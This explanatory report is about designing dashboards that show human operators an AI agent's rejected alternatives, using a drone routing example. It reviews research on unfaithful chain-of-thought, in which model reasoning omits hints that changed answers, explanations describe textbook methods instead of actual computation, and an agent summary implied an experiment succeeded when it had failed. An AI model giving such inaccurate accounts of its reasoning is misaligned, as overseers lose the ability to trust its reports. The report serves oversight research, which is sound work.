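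A prediction set corrects for this by listing as many labels as the classifier needs to reach a chosen accuracy. To build a set that contains the right label at least 90% of the time, developers take labelled cases that the classifier did not train on and record the score it gave the correct label in each. With 99 such cases, the tenth-lowest of those scores becomes the cut-off for including a label. If the cut-off is 0.15 and a new photograph scores 0.55 for a harmless mole, 0.25 for melanoma and 0.12 for a wart, the set contains the mole and the melanoma.

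The 90% figure is an average over many cases and doesn't guarantee the result for this patient. It can be wrong if the clinic's patients differ from those in the test cases. The set also includes no reasons. The wart is missing because its score was low, so there is no broken constraint for a doctor to check.

### What a language model leaves behind

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software can log these probabilities. But knowing that a report nearly began with "The" instead of "Route" doesn't help an operator. To show alternative plans, designers have to use the model's reasoning text, repeated samples, or a list that a model writes afterwards.

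Reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, is what the model writes before its answer. It may mention routes B and C and give reasons for rejecting them, and it at least predates the choice.

Repeated sampling means giving the model the same task many times and counting the answers. If 14 of 20 runs choose A and 6 choose B, B is a realistic alternative for this model. The count shows what the model tends to choose, not what it considered in the run the operator is supervising. Sampling can also miss rare answers. An option that the model chooses 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not appearing in 20 runs, and seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes 59 runs. Sampling is least useful for implicit choices, where models tend to repeat one interpretation.

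A list of alternatives that the model writes after the decision is the easiest to obtain and the least certain to be accurate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the standard method of carrying the one. A model's list of rejected routes may likewise describe how such a choice is normally made rather than how the model made it.

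### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the answer?

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects the process that produced the answer) from its plausibility (whether it convinces people). Nobody can observe that process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on indirect evidence, and conclusions vary with the task and the model.

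In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning text mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or information the model should not have had. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the time. Young also reports earlier results from Chen and colleagues (2025), who used the same six kinds of hint.

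| Model | Share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Chen and colleagues |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 | 39.7% | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% | Young |

Acknowledgment also varied with the kind of hint. Across the 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged a user's suggestion in 53.9% of cases and an appeal to consistency in only 35.5%. For the drone, a dispatcher's remark that "A looks fine to me" could settle the choice, while the reasoning text presents a careful trade-off between minutes and risk. The operator would then see a reason for rejecting B that had no effect on the decision.

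These percentages are rough. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for users' suggestions, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The difference between the reasoning and the final answers was larger, as a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A dashboard that takes its alternatives from the final answer is therefore likely to omit information that was in the reasoning.

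Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that an incomplete reasoning text can still help people monitor a model, even if it does not mirror the computation exactly. Hint tests can show that the text left out an influence, but they do not test whether the options listed as rejected played any part in the decision.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests this more directly. Small open models chose between candidates, such as films, based on short profiles, then named the one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In one case, the reason a model gave for ruling out a film was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of about the same length did not change the answer.

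Across 387 such cases from three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an unrelated sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The effect did not reappear in three other models, or in the original three when they had six candidates to choose from. Rastogi's strongest result came with six candidates, where adding an unrelated sentence to the rival the model had named changed the choice more often than adding it to a candidate the model had not mentioned. This suggests that, at least for small models, the name of a rejected option may be more informative to an operator than the reason given for rejecting it.

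About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained what was described as missing. Asking for a rejection raised the share of cases that included one from 20.8% to 72.5%, but left this error rate unchanged. A dashboard can catch such errors easily because it only needs to compare the stated reason with the input. For example, if the agent writes that route B has no landing site on file, the software can check the file.

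*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a wider version of the test, in which reasoning counts as faithful if the model behaves as its reasons imply when the relevant facts change. Suppose the drone agent writes that it rejected B only because B would miss a 25-minute deadline. A tester moves the deadline to 30 minutes and runs the agent again. If it still picks A, the deadline was not the deciding reason. A dashboard could run this check on important decisions, though each reason would need an extra run.

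Even a complete transcript can leave out a real alternative. In the same 2025 work, Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. The model ended the line with "rabbit" and never wrote "habit". When the researchers suppressed the internal activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This example concerns single words, not plans, and the researchers said their tracing gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

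Designers can avoid part of the problem by having other software make the choice. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the language model translates a question into code, which is then run to produce the answer. A drone agent could likewise write out the routing problem and pass it to a search planner, whose log would accurately record the routes. The operator would still have to check the translation, which could contain an implicit choice, such as treating one point of risk as equal to one minute.

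### How Atlas and Sidecar capture alternatives

Atlas, the workspace that shows a research agent's run as a tree, has the agent record its alternatives while it works. Its unattended runs repeat five phases: explore, direct, analyse, experiment and reflect. Suh and colleagues publish the prompts for each. In the direct phase, which narrows the work down, the agent has to write a decision block that opens with what it selected and explains why this serves the research goal better than the runner-up. It lists other options on separate lines that begin "Deferred" or "Ruled out". Further lines name the exact hypotheses or papers the agent worked on, so the software can link each step in the tree to its sources.

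Having the agent write each entry during the turn it describes is better than asking for a summary the next morning. But the prompts for the direct and reflect phases call for two or three deferred options, and the direct prompt allows the agent to omit them only if there is just one plausible path. The runs in the user study averaged 15.9 turns and 22.2 deferred options. If each turn was one phase, this quota alone would produce about 13 to 19 of those options. The agent may have generated some of them only to meet the quota.

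Other alternatives were certainly real, because the instructions for the study's runs required exactly four hypotheses per cycle and experiments on only two, leaving two written hypotheses untested. Designers can tell these cases apart by checking whether an option appears in the log before the line that sets it aside. Ruled-out options, at 6.2 per run, may be more reliable in this respect, since the direct prompt reserves the label for paths that are truly dead and sets no quota.

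*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai et al., 2026) describes Sidecar, a browser extension that runs alongside an agent while it writes software or generates video. Sidecar collects the conversation, the visible reasoning, the code as it arrives and frames from finished clips. A second, faster model, rather than the main agent, reads this material and writes short "decision" cards about the agent's implicit choices. In the paper's example, a user asks for a tool to organise a shared meal, and a card shows that the agent has picked a formula for the number of dishes.

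The second model starts extracting decisions only once it has a minimum amount of evidence. Before then, Sidecar shows suggestions based on the user's prompt rather than on what the agent did. Each card cites its source, so a user can open the dishes card and see the formula in the code.

This suits implicit choices, because the formula is in the code whether or not the agent considered another one. The citation shows that the agent made the choice, but not that it rejected anything. If Sidecar's chat then proposes a different formula, that alternative is new. The evidence threshold reduces the number of cards with no basis, but the second model can still misread good evidence. Pu and colleagues measured how people used the cards but did not score the cards for accuracy. Participants said the cards revealed gaps in their own prompts. The cards also have less evidence to draw on in video work,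 where the agent reveals little until the clip is finished.

### Labels for the operator

An operator can't tell which of these methods produced a line of text just by reading it. The dashboard therefore has to label each piece of information as computed at the time of the choice, reconstructed later from the record, or newly generated. One route may need several labels, because its score and the reason for rejecting it can come from different sources.

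| Line on the drone dashboard | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Route B: score 27 | the planner's log | computed at the time |
| "B lost because the clinic needs the supplies quickly" | a language model's reading of the log | reconstructed later |
| Coastal route: score 31 | a new run after the operator asked about the coast | newly generated |

An agent's own note, such as a "Ruled out" line in Atlas, falls between the first two labels. The agent wrote it at the time, but the tests of stated reasoning give little ground for assuming that the stated reason decided the choice. The safer label for that reason is "reconstructed", with a link to the original text. The option itself can count as computed at the time if the log shows that the agent worked on it before choosing.

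Newly generated figures also need a timestamp, because conditions may have changed. If the agent chose A at 14:00 and the operator asks about B at 14:10, a new run will use wind data from 14:10. B might now score 22 and beat A. The operator would then have a good reason to switch, but no evidence that the agent chose badly at 14:00.

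## Ways of displaying alternatives that designers have built

Designers with an accurate record of rejected alternatives still need to lay it out so operators can use it. In the Atlas study by Suh and colleagues, the transcript in the ordinary chat workspace contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out paths as the tree, but participants often had trouble finding them there.

### Eight choices that shape a display

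In November 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published a design space (a structured list of a designer's choices) for displays that show several options at once. They searched for papers using ten keywords, including "counterfactual explanations", "decision trees" and "multiverse analysis" (running a data analysis in many defensible ways). They searched each keyword alone and with "user", "human" or "survey" added, and took the top 100 results from each of the forty searches. This gave 2,402 different papers with abstracts.

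A language model helped to cut these to 1,080. The first author then rated those for relevance, kept 75 and added two more. The last step removed papers that did not meet all the criteria. For example, a paper had to include a visual tool in which a person and software share the work and the person interprets the outcomes. Three of the researchers then drew eight dimensions from the remaining 56 papers.

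| Dimension | Main options | A possible choice for the drone dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | improve understanding, bring in the user's perspective, improve performance, foster creativity | let the operator apply what they know about the cargo |
| Structure | decisions that depend on earlier ones, independent decisions, a set of outcomes | a set of finished routes |
| Initiative | user, agent, both, or fixed by the design | the agent proposes routes and the operator can ask for others |
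| Timing | once, in repeated rounds, in a fixed sequence, on demand | once before take-off, then on demand |
| Quantity | all options, a sample, the current step only, no outcomes at first | the runner-up and any ruled-out routes |
| Explanation | preferred choice, details, differences, sensitivity, performance, trends | the differences from A and the switching point |
| Visualization | a collection, or a display of dependencies | a table |
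| Interaction | choose or edit, navigate, summarise, get details, request more | choose B, or open its details |

Designers settle the objective and structure first, because other choices depend on them. If early decisions limit later ones, the display needs something like a tree to show which led to which, while a set of finished outcomes can go in a list. A display meant to improve understanding often has to show many options, and a crowded display needs filters, zooming and summaries. The number of options shown depends partly on timing, since showing only the current step suits a person and agent who take turns. A display that offers more options on demand needs a control for requesting them.

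These links are patterns in existing designs and don't show what works best. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested one dimension, quantity, in an experiment with 48 people. Their keywords also lean towards data analysis, creative work and explanations of models, so the design space may fit an analyst reviewing a finished run better than a drone operator with seconds to decide.

### Ranked lists and comparison tables

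A ranked list quickly shows which option scored best, but not how close the others came. Route B would be second whether it scored 24.1 or 60. Printing the scores fixes this, but still leaves out the agent's rate for risk. Ruled-out options have no score to rank, so a list can easily omit route C, even though a phone call might reopen it.

A comparison table shows how the options differ on each measure. Atlas offers a table as one of six views of a run's papers, hypotheses and results. One participant, a visualization researcher, found the table the most useful view because it was the easiest to interpret. The participant was less sure of a view that clustered similar items because the basis for the clusters was unclear. As a table grows, the overall pattern becomes hard to see. Comparing eight routes on four measures takes 32 figures, and the layout doesn't show which measures most influenced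 the agent's decision.

For their experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combines a table with a plot. Each column of the table is one way of analysing the data, and filled boxes mark its choices, such as which variables to include. The plot above the table shows each column's result, sorted from smallest to largest. A reader can see whether the smallest or largest results share a choice, which would be hard to find in nine separate reports.

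### Plots that put options on a shared scale

A parallel-coordinates plot has one vertical axis for each measure. Each option has a mark on every axis, and a line often joins its marks. Better values are usually higher on the axis. The lines for two options cross when each is better on a different measure, so an operator can see what they would give up by switching.

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes how designers developed a similar plot for IMPACT, a simulated system for defending a military base with unmanned vehicles. The agent recommends plan A and offers a slightly worse plan B. In the first version, pie charts showed how much each factor counted, but they were stacked vertically and operators had to read them one after another. The second version puts both plans on the same scales for time, coverage, fuel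 endurance and general capability. The agent's most important measure comes first and has the widest column. A hollow circle marks an uncertain value, and a text box gives the reason for the uncertainty.

*Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) gives some support for dropping the pie charts. Its 12 participants found the state and priority of a plan's measures faster with a bar chart than with a pie chart, and they preferred the bar chart. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) cites another 2015 study by Behymer's team, in which people compared plans on specific measures faster with a plot than with a chart or matrix.

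Perelman and colleagues used this work to design the Comparator Display for crews who supervise robotic combat vehicles. In their example, the software plans one route to save fuel, another to keep a good radio signal and a third to avoid possible roadside bombs. The display rates all three routes on all three measures, so the crew can see the trade-offs.

The weakness of such a plot is its scale, because minutes and percentages have no common unit. For a measure where lower is better, the latest version of the Comparator Display calculates the height of each mark as

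height = (2 − *x* ÷ *m*) + |lowest value of (2 − *x* ÷ *m*) among the routes|

where *x* is the route's value and *m* is the lowest value among the routes. The gap between two routes is therefore their difference divided by *m*. For drone routes A and B, the time gap is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3, and the risk gap is 3 ÷ 1, or 3.

| | Height for time | Height for risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
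| Route B | 1.4 | 3 | 4.4 |

The risk gap looks ten times as large as the time gap, although the time gap counts for twice as much at the agent's rate (six minutes against three). An operator would see B far ahead and wonder why the agent chose A. In effect, the plot replaces the agent's weights with ones that nobody chose. The IMPACT plot reduces this problem by showing the weights, and Perelman and colleagues recommend that operators be able to see and change them.

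Their evaluation tested whether people could work out what the software had considered when planning a route: ease of movement, electronic threats, physical threats or all of these. It did not test whether people choose better routes with the display. Ten civilian employees of the Army laboratory saw one route at a time, in 44 trials with only a map and then the same 44 with the Comparator Display. Nine of the ten improved, with an average gain of about 16%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone used the map alone first. Participants also found the scale hard to understand, because it rated each route against the shortest one. The formula above is for the revised scale, which the experiment did not test.

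### Route maps

A map shows where a route goes and what it passes. Side-by-side maps clearly show when two routes use different valleys, but they leave out anything without a location, such as how heavily the agent weighs risk. Length can also mislead, because a route that looks shorter may be slower in a headwind.

The second IMPACT display has one map for each plan. Faster vehicles have larger icons, and fainter icons mark vehicles whose abilities or arrival times are uncertain. The designers added this information because participants had made little use of the map in the first version.

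The Army laboratory also built a Transparent Route Planner, which draws the vehicle's full route. The older screen only connected the start and destination, so the crew couldn't tell whether the vehicle would drive through a city's alleys or around the city. The same ten employees looked at each type of screen and drew the path they expected the vehicle to take. The average area between the drawn and actual paths was about 83% smaller with the new planner, but participants only had to copy the path it showed. The result confirms that the older screen left out important information. It gives no evidence about comparing routes, because each trial showed only one.

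### Plots of the spread of outcomes

The decision-space plots of Drury and colleagues chart the spread of simulated costs to show how badly each option could turn out, but they can hide rare disasters. A box plot draws a box around the middle half of the outcomes. Route A fails on only 4% of flights, so its failures appear as a few dots far from the box. If each failure means a 24-hour delay, the axis has to stretch so far that 20 and 26 minutes look the same. For the drone, printing the chance of failure separately and plotting only the times of successful flights would be clearer.

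Ranges also hide which outcomes occur together. Suppose wind adds the same delay, between zero and eight minutes, to both routes. A takes 20 to 28 minutes and B takes 26 to 34, so the ranges overlap. An operator might conclude that B is sometimes faster, but A is six minutes faster in any given wind. Plotting the difference between the routes would avoid this mistake.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn about summaries that mix uncertainty about the world with the range of choices an analyst could make. If route A wins under 15 of 20 possible rates for risk, that does not mean it has a 75% chance of being the better route, because the count depends on which rates the designer chose to include.

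### Branching trees

A tree shows where the agent changed direction and which options it left behind. In Atlas, the research goal is at the root and each later node is one turn by the agent. Clicking a node opens a card that explains what the agent did and how the step served the goal. Eight of the 14 study participants treated the deferred and ruled-out branches as a list of things to try next. One of six people who later used Atlas in their own work discovered from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve a dataset, although the chat summary had suggested that the experiment ran successfully.

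Trees make it hard to see how much better one branch was than another, because the figures for each option sit in separate places. They also grow quickly. One run in the study was 15 levels deep, with 49 deferred and 10 ruled-out options. Three participants found it easier to keep their place in the plain chat workspace, though two of them attributed this to still learning Atlas.

Designers can also draw up a tree before the agent acts. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses a goal-plan tree, which lists the plans available for each goal and the condition each plan requires. For example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee can get it from the kitchen if it has a staff card, from a colleague's office if Ann is in, or from a shop if it has money. Because the tree includes these conditions, a dashboard based on it could show that the office option failed because Ann was out and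 will be available again when she returns.

A diagram of only the path the agent took can make a wrong result look sound. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check finished answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand.

| Summary | What it showed | Accuracy on wrong answers | Average time, all answers |
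|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | the agent's main steps | 39% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | a short text with links to evidence | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The figures are only suggestive, because each summary was paired with different tasks and people spent longest on the specification.

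The list of assumptions is still worth borrowing, because it can include implicit choices that a tree of recorded alternatives leaves out. For the drone, one line could read "Assumed: one point of failure risk is worth one minute". Several participants praised the assumptions, and one liked that they pointed to other options.

### The drone choice in three displays

Besides the basic scores, each display of the drone case below shows why an option was rejected, how far it scored behind A, and what change would reverse the choice. B would be chosen if a failed delivery counted as a loss of more than 3 hours 20 minutes. C would need the airspace to reopen, but that might not be enough. C takes 17 minutes, so at the agent's rate it beats A's score of 24 only if its failure risk is below 7%.

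A ranked list suits an operator with a few seconds:

1. Route A: score 24. Chosen.
2. Route B: score 27, 3 behind. Slower. Better if a failed delivery costs more than 3 h 20 min.
3. Route C: no score. Airspace closed. Better if it reopens and failure risk is under 7%.

A table takes longer to read but lets the operator check the reasoning:

| | Route A (chosen) | Route B (runner-up) | Route C (ruled out) |
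|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 20 min | 26 min | 17 min |
| Chance of failure | 4% | 1% | not calculated |
| Score | 24 | 27 | none |
| Margin behind A | – | 3 | none |
| Reason for rejection | – | 6 minutes slower, which outweighs 3 points less risk | crosses closed airspace |
| What would reverse the choice | – | a failed delivery costs more than 3 h 20 min | airspace reopens and failure risk is under 7% |

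A tree has room for the deferred option, which has no figures to put in a table:

```
Deliver the medical supplies
├─ Fly now
│  ├─ Route A: CHOSEN, score 24
│  ├─ Route B: REJECTED, score 27 (3 behind), slower
│  │    Reverse if: failed delivery costs over 3 h 20 min
│  └─ Route C: RULED OUT, crosses closed airspace
│       Reverse if: airspace reopens and risk is under 7%
└─ Wait at relay station: DEFERRED, not scored
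     Reopen if: airspace is due to reopen soon
```

For a choice this small, the table is probably the best default, with the list for emergencies. The tree becomes more useful when an agent makes dozens of choices in a row.

Designers can also let operators explore what would reverse a decision. Cha and colleagues describe four controls that Shaikh and Goodrich built for balancing speed, stealth and safety in a robot's route. Users found a paint palette, on which they mixed a colour for each priority, the most appealing and the easiest to use. They least liked a control that had them draw a route and see how it compared with the best and worst possible ones. However, a control that people like may not lead to better routes. On the drone dashboard, a slider for the value of a point of risk would let the operator find the switching point, but it would never show a compromise like route D.

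### Grouping and detail on demand

Atlas keeps its tree readable by collapsing neighbouring ruled-out paths into one tile. Zooming in shows each path and the reason for closing it. But a tile that only counts the paths doesn't show whether the agent closed them because of a firm rule or a debatable judgement. Grouping the paths by reason would be more useful, because an operator who sees "3 routes: airspace closed" knows that one phone call could reopen all three.

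People like an overview that they can open for detail, but many don't open it. In the Magentic-UI study, some participants skipped screenshots when several supported the same point, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. Most of the six people who used Atlas in their own work stayed in the chat and did not discover the other views of their results on their own. So the runner-up and the change that would reverse the choice should be visible without a click, while full logs and calculations can stay hidden until someone opens them.

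Operators may also want an option that the dashboard did not prepare. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web tool that answers a user's question by making a new plan, much as Krarup and colleagues do. Making plans on request keeps unwanted alternatives off the screen, but it only helps an operator who already suspects that something is missing.

### Before, during or after the action

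Showing options before the agent acts gives the operator the most freedom to change the decision. It can also reveal what the operator wants. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) argues that people leave trade-offs out when they state their preferences, and notice them when they see concrete options. A drone operator may say "get it there fast" and then choose B after seeing that A is four times as likely to fail. However, showing options first delays every decision, including the ones where the agent was right.

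An alternative can lose value quickly once an action has begun. Suppose a point of risk is worth four minutes, so that B is better by six minutes, and the routes split at take-off. After *t* minutes on A, switching to B means spending *t* minutes flying back and losing *t* minutes of progress on A. If all of A's risk still lies ahead, the gain from switching is 6 − 2*t* minutes, which reaches zero after three minutes. A dashboard that shows B during the flight should therefore show the time left to switch, and remove the suggestion when that time runs out.

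Interruptions work better if the operator can do more than approve or refuse. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, four of the 12 participants wanted to propose a different action when Magentic-UI paused for approval. One Atlas participant wanted checkpoints before important decisions, but Atlas shows its tree only for review.

Showing alternatives afterwards avoids interruptions. It suits work that is easy to redo, such as a data analysis, and work where the agent can stop before the irreversible step. In the aquarium example, an agent could look up both resident and non-resident prices without asking, then show them before it buys the tickets. Once a drone has landed, seeing B can't help that delivery, but the operator can learn from it that the agent's rate for risk needs changing before the next one.

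## Simulator experiments that explain the agent's choice over another option

In a simulator, researchers can decide in advance which of an agent's choices will be wrong, then count how many of those errors operators catch. Most of these experiments keep the options the same and change what operators learn about them. They are good evidence about explanations, but weaker evidence about whether a dashboard should show rejected options at all.

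*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants commanded a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which an agent suggested detours for a military convoy. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues) studies a NASA planner that recommends a new airport when an aircraft can't land at its destination. *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust* (Luo, Du and Yang) uses a computer game in which an assistant recommends the next move.

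| Study | Wrong recommendations | Rejected option on screen? | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | 3 in 8 | always, as the backup plan | reasons and uncertainty |
| Wright and colleagues, experiment 1 | 2 in 6 | always, with its hazards | reasons, and the age of the information |
| Wright and colleagues, experiment 2 | 2 in 6 | always, with the hazards on both routes | the same |
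| Sadler and colleagues | none, by the planner's own scoring | only if the pilot asked | an estimate of success, and reasons |
| Luo and colleagues | none on purpose | only when the display was on | a full list of options with odds and scores |

### Agents that are wrong too often or never

Some agents in these experiments were wrong far more often than a useful agent would be, and the others were not designed to make errors. The high error rates let participants encounter enough errors in a short session. Participants in the convoy experiments made 18 decisions in about 90 minutes, and the agent was wrong in six of them. If it had been wrong 3% of the time, each participant would have needed 200 decisions, or nearly 17 hours, to see six errors.

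As the break-even calculation for the drone display showed, any display that makes people more willing to switch from the agent's choice has an advantage when the agent is often wrong. A display that did well in these simulators might therefore do harm when used with an agent that makes fewer errors.

The airport and game studies have the opposite problem. If the agent's advice is always nearly optimal, a display that persuades people to accept all of it will look like a success.

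### Reasons next to the recommendation

In the study by Mercado and colleagues, the agent made mistakes because it lacked information that the participants had, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The participants were in the same position as a drone operator who knows that the cargo is irreplaceable when this is missing from the agent's data.

Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. The lowest level gave basic information about the plans, the next added the agent's reasons, and the highest added projections with their uncertainty. As the level rose, participants performed better, trusted the agent more, and found it more usable. Their response times and workload did not increase.

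This suggests that when a dashboard already shows a runner-up, operators use it better if they know why the agent ranked it second. It isn't evidence that adding a runner-up helps, because the backup plan appeared at every level.

In the first convoy experiment, participants supervised three vehicles on a planned route while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from command. When an icon on the map marked a possible hazard ahead, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour. The participant could accept it or stay on the planned route, which was the option RoboLeader had rejected. In two of the six cases in each mission, messages from command included the information participants needed to see that the detour was a mistake.

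Wright and colleagues analysed data from 60 participants in three groups of 20. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw a reason, such as dense fog on the planned route. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. All three groups saw hazards on the planned route but none on the detour. The researchers told them the detour was at least as safe as the planned route.

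Participants who saw only the recommendation accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions, while those who also saw a reason accepted an average of 1.14. Individual results varied widely. Eight participants accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had seen no reasons.

The reasons mostly repeated what the map icons already showed, and every group had the information it needed to choose correctly. The benefit therefore seems to have come from putting the reason next to the recommendation. This may be because a participant who reads "dense fog" there can more easily connect it with an earlier message that the fog has cleared. For the drone, writing "airspace closed" next to route C may help even if the map already shades the closure in red.

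The improvement in the total score was smaller and less certain. Participants given reasons made 15.7 correct decisions out of 18, against 14.1 for those given none, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Accepting every suggestion would have scored 12, so participants without reasons added only about two correct decisions to what the agent would have achieved alone.

### Adding the age of the information

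The third group, which also saw how old the information was, accepted an average of 2.65 of the six wrong suggestions, more than twice as many as the group that saw only reasons and not many fewer than the group that saw no reasons.

Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous and led people to defer to the agent. Participants had been told what the number of hours meant but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of fog might be out of date, but a roadside bomb report of the same age might not be. Participants had to work this out for themselves for each hazard.

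The second experiment supports this account less strongly. The group that saw the age of the information again accepted the most wrong suggestions, 1.50 compared with 0.90 for the group that saw only reasons, but the difference was not significant. Wright and colleagues still conclude that ambiguous detail encouraged complacency in this experiment.

The result is a reason to be careful with timestamps, but not to remove them. A drone operator who reads "closure reported 4 hours ago" has the same problem as the convoy participants. An operator who reads "closure ends at 15:00" knows when route C could become available. If the agent doesn't know when the closure ends, the dashboard could show "may be out of date, check with air traffic control".

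### Showing the hazards on both routes

In the second convoy experiment, 60 new participants saw hazards on both the planned route and the detour. The reasons were also more detailed, with each hazard's weight in RoboLeader's decision marked as high, medium or low. This is closer to the comparison a dashboard of alternatives is meant to support, because participants could see what was wrong with each option.

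| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on the planned route only** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
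| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |

The columns without reasons give the cleanest comparison because the two experiments differ there only in the icons on the map. Adding hazards on the detour cut wrong acceptances from 3.25 to 1.00 but raised wrong rejections from 0.85 to 3.75. The total score did not improve, and in the groups with reasons it fell significantly, by more than two correct decisions.

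Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, a dissertation on the same experiments, notes that people with more information about their surroundings rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations, however much of its reasoning they saw. They had become more sceptical of the agent without becoming better at telling when it was wrong. If the researchers had counted only wrong acceptances, the second experiment would have looked like a clear success for showing more information.

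The same break-even calculation gives very different results for the two changes to the convoy display.

| Change to the display | Extra wrong suggestions rejected | Extra right suggestions rejected | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding reasons, with hazards on the planned route only | 35 points | 2 points | about 6% |
| Adding hazards on the detour, without reasons | 38 points | 24 points | about 39% |

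The agent was wrong in 33% of cases, which is above the first break-even point and below the second. Both break-even points are rough estimates, because people might behave differently with an agent that was wrong less often. The second row also compares people from separate experiments, and the researchers had not randomly assigned them to those experiments. But the two changes led people to catch almost the same number of errors, and one of them caused about twelve times as many needless overrides.

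Part of the increase may reflect disagreement about risk. A participant could weigh a possible sniper on one route and dense fog on the other differently from RoboLeader and reject its suggestion for a sensible reason, but the experiment would still count this as an error. Showing RoboLeader's weights did not solve this, as participants with weighted reasons rejected 3.80 right suggestions and those without rejected 3.75. The labels "high", "medium" and "low" may have been too vague, since they do not show how many low-weight hazards equal one high-weight hazard. A switching point, such as a delay of 3 hours 20 minutes for the drone, gives the operator something definite to compare with what they know.

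### When pilots asked about other airports

Operators often have to ask for a rejected option before they see it. Sadler and colleagues recorded when operators ask. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground dispatchers, finding new airports for six aircraft at a time under time pressure. Each pilot handled six scenarios, for a total of 432 diversions.

The planner scored the runways within 200 nautical miles of the aircraft and recommended the one with the lowest risk. The pilots could ask it about any other runway. In the basic version, they saw the recommended airport and facts such as the runway's length. A second version added the chance of landing at the first attempt, and a third also explained that estimate. After a failed attempt, the aircraft had to fly around and try again. The recommended airport offered at least an 80% chance for half of the aircraft, while the best available chance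 for the rest was between 40% and 65%.

| Share of cases in which pilots looked into another airport | Recommendation only | With the chance of success | With the chance and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk recommendation | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk recommendation | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Without the estimate, pilots looked at other airports equally often whether the risk was high or low. They could consult the weather reports and charts behind the recommendation, but their behaviour suggests that they didn't notice the difference in risk. With the estimate, they looked at other airports about half as often when the risk was low and as often as before when it was high. The written reasons made almost no further difference.

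A good score on the recommended option therefore makes people less likely to look at the others. This saves time when the score is right, but a pilot who sees "95%" is less likely to discover that the planner used an old weather report. Pilots checked the weather data or charts behind a recommendation in 62–65% of cases when no score was shown, and in 28–44% when one was.

Route A in the drone case has a 96% chance of success, so it would look like one of the low-risk airports. If drone operators behaved like these pilots, more than 60% would never open route B. This is another reason to keep the runner-up visible without a click.

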